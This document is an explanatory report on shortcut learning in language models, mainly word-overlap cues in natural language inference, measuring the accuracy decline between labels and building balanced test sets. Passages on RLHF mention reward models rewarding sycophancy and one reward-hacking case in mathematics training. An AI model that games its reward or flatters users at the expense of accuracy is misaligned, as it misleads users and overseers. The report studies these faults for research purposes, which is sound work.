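# Shortcut learning in instruction-tuned and RLHF-trained language models, and how to measure it by the accuracy decline between labels

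## What a shortcut is and why two accuracies show it

Shortcut learning happens when a model learns a rule that relies on a surface feature of the input, one that usually accompanies the right answer, and ignores what the input means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected cases from across machine learning, including an image classifier that recognised cows by the grass around them and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from. For language models, much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is.

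Suppose the premise is "The judges supported the manager and the lawyers" and the hypothesis is "The lawyers supported the manager." The right answer is non-entailment, because the judges did the supporting and the premise leaves open what the lawyers did. A program that answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise gets this wrong, since "lawyers", "supported" and "manager" all occur there. If the hypothesis is instead "The judges supported the lawyers", the program answers "entailment" again and is right. Its rule ignores word order, so it cannot tell the two cases apart.

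*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set of pairs like these, to catch models that work like the word-matcher. A **shortcut** here is a decision rule that uses a surface feature in place of the meaning the task requires. The surface feature is the **cue**, which in HANS is word overlap between the two sentences. The cue points to the **favoured label**, which in HANS is entailment. The other label, non-entailment, is the **disfavoured label**, and a model that follows the cue gets the items with that label wrong.

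A different cue can favour a different label. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, describes NLI models that tend to answer "contradiction" whenever a word such as "never" or "no" appears. A model that relied on this cue would wrongly answer "contradiction" for "The committee never met in May" and "The committee did not meet on 3 May", where the first sentence entails the second. The review also covers cues other than particular words, such as the position of an answer within a passage or the style of the writing.

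### Why ordinary test scores hide shortcuts

Developers usually test a model on examples set aside at random from the same collection as the training data, so any regularity in the training data, even an accidental one, also holds in the test data. In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned where the objects were. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all do well on pictures with the original arrangement, so a test on those pictures could not show which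 rule the network used.

NLI collections have the same weakness because of how people write them. Crowd workers often have to supply a hypothesis that a given premise entails. An easy way to do this is to delete some words from the premise, and Du and colleagues trace the overlap cue to this habit. In MNLI, a widely used collection with 392,702 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted the pairs whose hypothesis used only words from the premise. They found that 2,158 supported the word-overlap rule and 261 contradicted it, so the rule is right about 89% of the time where it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could account for these with a second shortcut based on negation and keep the first.

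A model that relies on the shortcut loses very little accuracy on an ordinary test. The 261 exceptions are about 0.07% of the collection, so a test set of 10,000 pairs with the same mix would contain about seven of them, and a model that failed all seven would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point. When McCoy and colleagues trained BERT, then a leading language model, on MNLI, it scored 84% on the MNLI test set. A model could reach that score with a good grasp of sentence meaning or by relying heavily on word overlap.

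### Splitting the score by label

A test that exposes the shortcut must make the cue useless for predicting the label. In HANS, every item has the cue, but only half have the label it favours. A model that relies only on the cue, high overlap, answers "entailment" every time, so it scores 100% on the entailment items and 0% on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as for a model that guesses at random. Overall accuracy therefore shows that something is wrong but can't distinguish the shortcut from guessing, whereas separate accuracies for the two labels can.

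The measure that this report follows is the difference between them, called the **decline** and written D:

D = accuracy on the favoured label − accuracy on the disfavoured label

D is measured in percentage points. Three extreme cases show how D and overall accuracy complement each other on a balanced test set, which has the same number of items for each label.

| How the model answers | Favoured label | Disfavoured label | Overall | D |
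|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the meaning, without mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| From the cue alone | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 |
| At random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Real models mostly fall somewhere between these cases, and a little algebra shows what D picks up there. Suppose a model follows the cue on a share *c* of the items, whatever their label. On the remaining items it goes by the meaning and is right with probability *r*. Following the cue always gives the right answer on favoured-label items and never on the others, so:

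- accuracy on the favoured label = *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*
- accuracy on the disfavoured label = (1 − *c*)*r*
- D = *c*

The term for skill, *r*, cancels out. If a model follows the cue on 30% of items and is right on 80% of the others, it scores 86% on the favoured label and 56% on the disfavoured one. D is 30 points, which equals the share of items on which the cue decided the answer. The overall accuracy of 71% depends on both quantities, so a model that never used the cue but was right 71% of the time would score the same.

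The cancellation assumes that *r* is the same for both labels, which may not be true. A model might lean towards "entailment" in every NLI question, with or without overlapping words. A model that always answered "entailment" would also score 100% and 0% on a test where every item carries the cue. A shortcut would produce a large D, but ruling out a general preference for one answer requires a comparison with items that lack the cue.

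Some real models come very close to the all-or-nothing case. HANS has three subsets, one for each type of overlap. McCoy and colleagues' MNLI-trained BERT scored 95% to 99% on the subsets' entailment items and 4% to 16% on their non-entailment items. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, reports similar results for a BERT model with ordinary training. Its accuracy was above 97% on entailment and about 1% to 10% on the three non-entailment subsets, a decline of more than 90 points. Its overall accuracy was 52%, which on its own would look like guessing.

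People do not show this pattern. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of HANS items to 95 crowd workers, who averaged 76%. In an earlier study, the same population of workers averaged 92% on MNLI, so the HANS items are hard. But the workers were right on 75% of the entailment items and 77% of the non-entailment items, which gives a D of −2 points. Difficulty lowered both accuracies about equally. A large gap between the two accuracies is therefore much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a low overall score, which difficulty alone can produce.

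### Tuned models and the 2024 study

The BERT result is fairly easy to explain, because the researchers had trained the model on a collection in which overlap nearly always went with entailment. The language models people now use have a more complicated training history, which starts with pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text. The resulting **base model** continues text where a user might expect an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B completed it with George W. Bush and then continued with unrelated scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave the dates of both terms and stopped.

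**Instruction tuning** is further supervised training on many tasks phrased as instructions with answers. Wei, Bosma and colleagues introduced the method in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They rewrote 62 existing datasets in this form, with ten phrasings for each. The tasks included NLI, and the prompts for classification tasks listed the permitted answers. Tuning improved the model's performance on most of the datasets they tested, even though they excluded each type of task from the tuning when they tested the model on it.

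In **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**, people compare whole answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert describes RLHF as now just one part of the training after pretraining, alongside newer methods such as reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A **tuned model** here means a base model after instruction tuning, RLHF or both.

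The prompt format also affects the result. In **zero-shot** prompting, the model receives only the instruction and the item. Testers can also add **in-context examples**, which are solved items placed before the new one. These can change the model's answers without changing its parameters. Tuned models generally return usable labels from zero-shot prompts, but base models often need examples to do so, which makes it harder to compare the two fairly.

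Earlier work had reported HANS accuracy separately for each label. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, extended this comparison to instruction-tuned and RLHF-trained models and used the difference between the two accuracies to measure how far a model relies on shortcuts. They tested three tuned models (ChatGPT, Alpaca and Flan-T5), and a base model of comparable size for each, on 1,000 HANS pairs, 500 for each label.

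They concluded that tuned models still take shortcuts. The accuracy declines they measured, roughly 16 to 55 points, are large enough to take seriously even though the test had no items without the cue. They also concluded that instruction tuning or RLHF causes the problem, because the base models showed little or no decline.

The claim about cause is disputed. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that word overlap distorts the internal representations of both base and instruction-tuned models, and they attributed this largely to pretraining. They tested representations, not NLI answers, so their results do not directly contradict the 2024 measurements. In *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) listed pretraining and instruction tuning as separate explanations for shortcuts in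 large language models and noted that research on the instruction-tuning explanation was still scarce.

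## How instruction tuning and RLHF can teach a shortcut

If tuning teaches a shortcut, the model must learn it from the tuning data. MNLI shows how one-sided ordinary data can be. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs that support and contradict the general word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. Under the subsequence rule, a premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly entail "The actor danced". Under the constituent rule, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly entail "The artist slept".

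| Rule | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. Without the subsequence pairs, the top row has 884 pairs that support the overlap rule and 189 that contradict it. The rule is therefore weakest where the hypothesis skips or reorders words, but even there it is right 82% of the time.

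### Why the exceptions carry so little weight

During training, a classifier gives each label a probability, and its loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the right label. Each training step changes the model's parameters to lower the average loss. Suppose a model has nothing but overlap to go on and gives "entailment" the same probability *p* on every full-overlap pair. Each supporting pair pushes *p* up with a force proportional to 1 − *p*, and each contradicting pair pushes it down with a force proportional to *p*. The forces balance when

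2,158 × (1 − *p*) = 261 × *p*, which gives *p* ≈ 0.89.

The exceptions therefore make the model 89% confident in "entailment" instead of certain. But a classifier outputs its most probable label, so this model would still output "entailment" every time, and on HANS it would do no better than a model that had never seen an exception.

A model that understood word order could do better, but training gives it little reward for doing so. At the balance point, the average loss on the full-overlap pairs is about 0.34 (in natural logarithms). These pairs make up only 0.6% of MNLI, so eliminating that loss would lower the average over the whole collection by about 0.002. For comparison, a model that gave equal probability to MNLI's three labels would have an average loss of 1.1. Understanding word order would help on other pairs too, so the total incentive is larger than 0.002.

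The model's design could also be at fault. BERT scored 0% on HANS pairs in which the subject and object are swapped ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"), even though earlier tests had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects. It had the relevant grammatical information but did not use it for NLI. Another model, SPINN, receives a parse tree of each sentence and did better than BERT on the subsequence pairs after training on the same data, so MNLI must contain some evidence against the rule. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the failure was largely due to the weakness of that evidence. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data made the errors less severe, which supports their conclusion.

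### From one dataset to a mixture of instructions

Instruction tuning reuses datasets of this kind. Wei and colleagues' collection included NLI tasks, and so does FlanV2, a later collection that fits existing datasets into fixed prompt templates. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) uses the part of FlanV2 that went into the tuning data for OLMo-2, an open model. That part includes e-SNLI, an NLI dataset with written explanations of the answers. The MNLI counts may not hold for e-SNLI, but McCoy and colleagues expected any NLI dataset written by crowd workers to encourage models to learn the overlap rules. The instruction format does not prevent this, because overlap still predicts the right label and the model still lowers its loss by giving that label a higher probability.

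Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks at once. A model fine-tuned on NLI alone needs only a link between feature and label, but Sun and colleagues proposed that a mixture of tasks teaches a three-part link between task, feature and label. For example, heavy word overlap predicts "entailment" in an NLI prompt but not in a translation prompt. A model would therefore learn the cue together with the signs of the task, such as the wording of the instruction and the available labels. When a HANS item appears in a familiar NLI prompt, the model recognises the task and applies the cue.

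Sun and colleagues offered this hypothesis to explain declines they had already measured, and they did not train a model to test it. ChatGPT's decline could shrink when they removed task or label wording from the prompt, which fits the hypothesis, but removing wording also changes the prompt in other ways. A direct test would be to tune copies of one base model on mixtures in which overlap favours one label in NLI prompts and a different label in some other task. If the hypothesis is right, changing only the instruction should then change which label the tuned models associate with overlap.

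The evidence is better for a weaker claim, that tuned models can improve by learning which answers a prompt permits. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model, on hundreds of tasks. They trained one version with full task definitions and another with definitions that, for classification tasks, only listed the labels. The two versions scored almost the same on unseen tasks. With a single training example per task, the share of answers in a permitted format rose from 27% to 97%, and accuracy on classification tasks rose from about 13% to 43%, close to the 42.6% from picking a permitted label at random. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model eventually learned more than the format. The experiment used a small model by current standards and did not test for cues such as word overlap, but it shows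 that a large gain from instruction tuning can come with little understanding of the task.

### When grammar stands in for subject matter

The form of a prompt can become a cue. Shaib and colleagues looked for links between a prompt's grammar and its subject area. A model whose training data often includes "Where is Paris located?" might answer "France" because questions with that grammatical pattern usually ask for a country. In one of their examples, a model gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

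To test this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 statements of fact. Each kind of fact, such as a person's occupation or a place's country, had its own grammatical template. The wording was neutral ("is generally understood to have a fundamental association with"), so it gave no hint of the kind of fact. The instruction-tuned 13B model scored 0.94 when a fact came in its usual template and 0.40 when it came in a template from another subject area. It still scored 0.93 when they kept the usual template but reversed the meaning by replacing key words with antonyms. Random words in the same template lowered the score to 0.13, so the grammatical pattern was not enough without a fluent sentence. The score dropped between subject areas at all three sizes, in both base and instruction-tuned versions.

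The evidence from real instruction data is weaker than the evidence from the controlled experiment. On the e-SNLI items in FlanV2, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy with synonyms in the template was 0.61 in-domain and 0.46 cross-domain. On Sentiment140, a set of messages labelled by sentiment, it was 0.85 and 0.48. But the researchers did not know exactly which templates the model had seen with which items, so they counted a template as in-domain if the model had answered the item correctly with the template's original wording, and as cross-domain if it had not. Any model that is sensitive to phrasing would do worse on templates it had already failed with, whether or not it had learned to associate grammar with subject matter. On e-SNLI, in-domain accuracy with antonyms was also only 0.35, close to chance for three labels, and a model that relied on the template should have done much better. The controlled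 experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to associate an answer with the form of a prompt, which is a premise of Sun and colleagues' hypothesis, but it does not show that an NLI prompt activates the overlap cue.

### Planting a cue and varying its strength

Researchers can test how one-sided the data must be to teach a shortcut by adding a cue and controlling how often it goes with the right answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) did this with two small models, Gemma 3 1B Instruct and Llama 3.2 1B, which had to classify sentences from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, as positive or negative. Singh calls both models instruction-tuned, but the Llama checkpoint named in the paper is the base version. In a chosen share of the training sentences, Singh put the negative ones in capitals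 and the positive ones in lower case, and left the rest unchanged.

On test sentences without the cue, Llama's accuracy was 93.2% after ordinary training and 49.0% after training with the cue in 99% of sentences, which is no better than guessing. Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. Llama was more accurate on sentences with the cue than on those without it by 14 points when the cue was in 90% of the training data, by 18 points at 95% and by 51 points at 99%. In this design the cue always matches the correct label, so raising its share only reduces the number of sentences from which the model has to learn sentiment some other way. Accuracy collapsed when only 1% of the training sentences lacked the cue. The exact figures are unstable, however. Llama scored 69.6% with the same 99% share in a separate run that served as the baseline for testing a fix.

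The type of cue also mattered. When Singh marked positive sentences with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:", Gemma still scored 84.2% without the cue after training at 99%. Singh used simple classifiers called probes to find the directions in the model's internal representations that encoded the cue and the sentiment. The probes identified the speaker label almost perfectly, but its direction was nearly at right angles to the one for sentiment. For capitals, the two directions were more closely aligned. A model can therefore represent a cue without relying on it much for its answer, so finding the cue in its representations does not prove a shortcut.

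Singh also used word overlap itself as the shortcut. An MNLI pair fit the shortcut if it had above-median overlap and was an entailment, or had below-median overlap and was not. After training on data in which 99% of pairs fit the shortcut, Llama scored 95.8% on test pairs that fit it and 81.1% on a balanced set, where overlap did not predict the label. The 14.7-point gap understates the effect because half of the balanced set also fit the shortcut. If Llama scored about 95.8% on that half too, its accuracy on the other half was about 66%, nearly 30 points lower.

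Reinforcement learning can produce shortcuts too. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer questions using a web search tool and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for Python. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. In each run, the researchers added one irrelevant cue, such as a made-up web-index tag, to the factual questions. They then tested the trained model on new mathematics problems with and without the cue, and measured how much more often it searched when the cue was present.

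After training, the web-index tag raised the share of problems on which the model searched by 19.9 percentage points on one mathematics test and 39.2 on another. Before training, the tag had made almost no difference. The model can search needlessly and still answer correctly, so a reward for correct answers alone often does not penalise the search, much as ordinary NLI training barely penalises the overlap rule.

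The researchers then used a different cue, an instruction to put the answer inside "answer" tags, and varied how often it appeared with questions that call for search.

| Training examples with the cue that call for search | Extra searches, DeepMath | Extra searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 points | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
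| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect is clear at 80% and above and nearly absent at 70% and below. There seems to be a threshold between the two, though the experiment used only one cue and one training run at each level, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether it holds elsewhere. The overlap rule's 89% accuracy in MNLI does not show that it is past the threshold, because about half of the training questions in the tool experiment had the cue, while only 0.6% of MNLI pairs have full overlap, and the training methods differ.

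A strong correlation was also not enough by itself to create a shortcut. When the researchers attached cues that suggested code to the mathematics problems, the model did not start using Python needlessly on factual questions. They point out that during training its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but stayed flat in mathematics. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that has earned reward, so a cue can become linked to a tool only once using the tool has begun to earn reward. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-like cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. If these results carry over to other tasks, a more capable model is not automatically safer from shortcuts, because it has more successful behaviour that can become linked to a cue.

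### How a reward model picks up style

RLHF has an extra step at which a shortcut can enter, the fitting of the reward model to people's choices between answers. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the usual formula turns the scores into a predicted preference:

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so any feature that differs between preferred and rejected answers can help predict the choice, even if it wasn't the reason for the choice.

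Suppose, for example, that the score includes a term *b* × length, with *b* starting at zero. At the first training step, when the model still scores all answers alike, *b* changes in proportion to the average difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, so it becomes positive if the preferred answers are longer on average. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes this process for style in general. Length can also come to raise the score indirectly. If people want thoroughness and more thorough answers tend to be longer, length helps predict which answer they choose.

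In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) identified both routes mathematically for models whose scores are weighted sums of features. They analysed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more probable it has become since training began, and then applies the same formula. In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) concluded that collecting more pairs from the same source does not remove the problem, because both routes depend on the kind of data and not on its amount.

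The way developers produce the pairs can add cues. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studied preference data in which all the answers came from a single pair of models. Any habit that distinguishes one model's writing from the other's then also distinguishes preferred from rejected answers. During DPO training on this data, the models' scores separated the two answers in each pair in a markedly different way than during training on data that used a varied pool of models and an outside judge. This difference came without a matching gain in quality. The study attributes it to extra signals in the single-pair data.

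A planted cue can also teach a reward model a shortcut. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If the phrase was added independently to each answer, exactly one answer had it in 68% of pairs, and that answer was the preferred one in 94% of those pairs. On test pairs where the phrase was unrelated to quality, a standard reward model picked the preferred answer 59.2% of the time, 11.4 points less than one trained on the original data. The effect may not come from the preference data alone, because the researchers started from a language model they had already trained to use the phrase.

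The same study shows that whether reward models favour or penalise a style depends on the data. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists wordiness among the features that reward models exploit, along with an agreeable tone and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. On mathematics problems, however, the standard reward models that Yang and colleagues tested gave lower scores to longer solutions, so a tester who assumed that reward models always favour length would have looked for the wrong shortcut.

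### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

A slight bias in the reward model can become a strong habit in the language model. RLHF usually rewards high scores but penalises the language model for moving too far from its starting point. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is a model in which

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(*r*/β).

Suppose two answers are equally good and were equally probable before training, but the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher for its style. By the preference formula, people would choose that answer only 55% of the time. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies its odds over the other answer by e², about 7.4, so the tuned model would choose it 88% of the time, or 98% with β = 0.05.

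*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this idealised case, with unlimited preference data and exact optimisation. The reward model then reproduces human preferences faithfully, so the sycophancy comes from the preferences themselves and optimisation increases it. Real training has limited data and inexact optimisation, which could change the size of the effect, but the study's experiments confirmed its direction.

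Flaws in the reward model can also grow during optimisation. In the mathematics experiments by Yang, Yang and colleagues, a standard reward model and an alternative, InfoRM, differed by less than two percentage points in how often they picked the better solution. After reinforcement learning, the language model trained with the standard reward model solved 67.8% of problems on the main tests. The one trained with InfoRM solved 48.0%, down from 66.9% before training. This was a case of reward hacking, in which the reward that InfoRM predicted had drifted away from the language model's real accuracy. The researchers think sensitivity to length plausibly contributed, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

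### Preferred styles and wrong labels

None of this shows that RLHF teaches a model to answer "entailment" when two sentences share words. The cues in the reward-model studies are properties of the answer, such as its length, and lead to a style that people or reward models favour, whereas the cue in HANS is a property of the question and leads to a wrong label. For RLHF to teach the overlap shortcut, the preference data would need to reward "entailment" more often when overlap was high and the answer was wrong, and these studies did not test for that.

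Human raters are not an obvious source of such a bias. The crowd workers McCoy and colleagues tested made about the same number of mistakes on each HANS label. If raters like them compared answers to HANS-style questions, their mistakes would add noise without linking overlap to entailment. A language model used as the judge, however, might already have the shortcut and pass it on.

RLHF can also affect the result of a HANS test more directly. If raters reward agreement, the tuned model may become more likely to answer "yes" to questions in general. In an NLI prompt where "yes" means entailment, this preference would produce an accuracy decline from entailment to non-entailment examples even if the model didn't use the overlap cue.

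In the 2024 tests, Flan-T5 and Alpaca, which had instruction tuning without RLHF, showed zero-shot declines of 55 and 32 points. ChatGPT, the only one of the three with RLHF, showed a decline of 26 points. The models differ in too many ways for this to show that RLHF reduces the shortcut, but the declines without RLHF are a reason to look first at the labelled examples in instruction data, rather than at human preferences, for the cause.

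## Building the balanced test set

The tester names the cue, states which label it favours, and collects an equal number of items for each label, all containing the cue, so that the cue cannot predict the label. The tester then fixes the prompt, the answer words and a rule for scoring replies that contain no usable answer. All of this should happen before the first run, because someone who has seen the results can usually find a cue, a favoured label or a scoring rule that makes an accuracy gap between labels look like a shortcut.

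### Naming the cue and the label it favours

The definition of the cue should be exact enough for a program to check. "High word overlap" is too vague, but "every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise" will do.

The tester also needs to know whether an item would keep its label without the cue. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) contrasts a director's name in a film review with a negation word in an NLI item. The name has no bearing on the review's sentiment, so a tester can replace "Spielberg" with another name and keep the label. The negation word is needed to work out the right label, even though models also misuse it as a cue. Word overlap is similar to negation, since changing the shared words changes what the sentences mean. HANS avoids this problem by keeping the cue in every item.

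The favoured label should come from counts in training data. *CKBP v2* (2023), a study of a commonsense dataset, uses a standard statistic to check whether single words go with a label:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of training items with the cue, p̂ is the share of those items with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the cue carried no information. For full overlap in MNLI, n is 2,419 and p̂ is 0.89. If a third of all pairs are entailments, z is about 58, so full overlap is clearly associated with entailment.

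A weak cue can have a large z, because z grows with the square root of n. *Competency Problems* (2021) assumes that no single feature should predict the label in a language-understanding task. It shows that if a dataset's writers are even slightly biased, more features will pass a significance test as the dataset grows. A tester should therefore also check p̂. A model gains little by relying on a word that goes with one label 51% of the time, however large z is. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their tuning data, so the tester often has to count cues in the nearest public dataset and treat each cue's direction as a prediction that the test could refute.

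### HANS as a model

McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for nouns (N), verbs (V), prepositions (P) and other words. One template that supports the subsequence rule has the premise "The N₁ V the N₂ P the N₃" and the hypothesis "The N₁ V the N₂". One that contradicts the rule has the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" and the hypothesis "The N₂ V". The table gives one supporting and one contradicting example for each of the three rules.

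| Rule | Right answer | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Entailment | The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. |
| Word overlap | Non-entailment | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. |
| Subsequence | Entailment | The authors called the judges near the doctor. | The authors called the judges. |
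| Subsequence | Non-entailment | The managers near the scientist resigned. | The scientist resigned. |
| Constituent | Entailment | Certainly the lawyers resigned. | The lawyers resigned. |
| Constituent | Non-entailment | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. |

Each rule has five templates that support it and five that contradict it. With 1,000 items per template, that makes 10,000 items per rule and 30,000 in all. The three rules are nested, so the word-overlap set excludes items that also fit the subsequence rule, and the subsequence set excludes items that also fit the constituent rule.

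Two other controls rule out simpler explanations for a right or wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order. Otherwise, a model given the premise "The student read the book" could reject the hypothesis "The book read the student" as absurd without comparing the sentences. They also used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in MNLI in every construction the templates needed. For example, to understand "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer", a model must know that a whole clause can follow "believed", and a model trained on MNLI had seen the verb used that way.

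In 2019 tests, BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI, each scored 93% to 100% on the entailment items of every subset. Their accuracy on the non-entailment items was below 10% in nine of the twelve combinations of model and subset, and never above 16%. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

The averages also combined constructions with very different declines. On passive sentences, BERT scored 100% on entailments and 0% on non-entailments, a decline of 100 points. On sentences with two nouns joined by "and", it scored 77% and 39%, a decline of 38 points. The mix of templates therefore affects D, and a tester who uses only part of HANS should draw equally from each template. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) did this with 3,000 items for each rule. Sun and colleagues drew their 1,000 items at random and fixed only the split between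 labels.

### Other ways to collect items

Templates give tight control but produce stiff, repetitive sentences. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) starts from real text instead. The task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, and one source is Quora Question Pairs, which has about 400,000 pairs of questions. In roughly 1,000 of those pairs, both questions contain exactly the same words. About 80% of these are paraphrases, so word overlap favours the label "duplicate".

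To get pairs that break the pattern, the researchers used a program that swapped words or phrases of the same type within a question and kept the results that a language model scored as natural. For example, it turned "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

BERT trained on the Quora collection scored over 90% on ordinary Quora pairs but 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. The low score is partly due to the mix of labels. Only 191 of the 677 PAWS development pairs are duplicates, so a program that always answered "duplicate" would score 28%, compared with 50% on a balanced set. Sun and colleagues balanced their version by drawing 150 pairs for each label. The small number of duplicates limits the size of a balanced set, and so how precisely it can measure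 D.

For their third test, Sun and colleagues filtered the film-review sentences in SST-2, an existing sentiment dataset, keeping those with at least two words from a list including "film" and "movie". This left 1,138 sentences, from which they drew 500 for each label. Every item has the cue and the labels are balanced, but they did not say in advance which label the words should favour. Reviewers write "movie" whether they liked the film or not. If 520 of 1,000 training sentences with "movie" were positive, compared with half of all training sentences, z would be only 1.3.

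Without a prediction of which label will have lower accuracy, a gap in either direction can count as evidence of a shortcut, and most models will show some gap. A general tendency to label sentences negative would also produce one. ChatGPT's declines of 7 to 12 points on this set, with ordinary instructions and solved examples in the prompt, are therefore much weaker evidence than its declines on HANS.

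Other studies give little reason to think that "movie" is a strong cue for sentiment. The ten main features that *UNMASK* lists for SST-2 are built from opinion words and phrases, such as "terrific", "awful" and "not enough". *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022) lists phrases such as "the movie" as an informative feature, but for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. The subjective sentences in that dataset came from reviews and the objective ones from plot summaries, so the phrases helped to identify the source. The same study confirms that numerical ratings are a shortcut in IMDb film reviews. Ratings would make a better cue for a sentiment test because a low score obviously favours "negative".

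A tester can also add a cue to existing items. Yuan and colleagues appended phrases such as "and green is not red" to hypotheses from MNLI. These phrases are always true, so they add a negation to every item without changing the right label. GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Some of this drop may come from the odd wording rather than the negation, because accuracy also fell, to 67.4%, when the researchers added phrases such as "and red is red" five times. They reported only overall accuracy for these sets, which is not enough to compute D.

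### Turning three labels into two

MNLI labels each sentence pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, where neutral means that the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. HANS combines contradiction and neutral into non-entailment because people can reasonably disagree about which of the two applies. For example, given the premise "The judge helped the actor", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral, because they may have helped each other, or a contradiction, because the premise suggests that only the judge helped.

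A tester can merge neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment" either after or before choosing the most probable label, and the two methods can give different answers. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25. Choosing the most probable label first gives "entailment". Adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities first gives "non-entailment", with a probability of 0.60. McCoy and colleagues found little difference between the methods, but only because their models nearly always gave one label more than half the probability. A less confident model could show a larger D under the first method.

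Offering three answers in the prompt also changes the baseline. A model that picks among three labels at random is right on a third of entailment items and two thirds of non-entailment items, so its D is −33 points. A preference for "neutral" can also lower D. In Yuan and colleagues' zero-shot tests, Mistral-7B chose "neutral" too often even on a balanced sample of MNLI. On the word-overlap part of HANS, it scored 53.9% on entailment and 96.2% on non-entailment. Such a preference could hide a real shortcut, so a two-label test should normally offer only two answers.

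### Prompts and unusable replies

The wording of the prompt and the answers can greatly change D. Sun and colleagues gave ChatGPT 32 solved examples in the prompt and tested it on HANS. Its decline was 26.7 points with full instructions and the answers "yes" and "no", but 0.6 points with no instructions and the arbitrary codes A4 and B6 as answers. A decline therefore describes a model with a particular prompt. Choosing several prompts in advance and reporting the result for each is safer than picking one afterwards.

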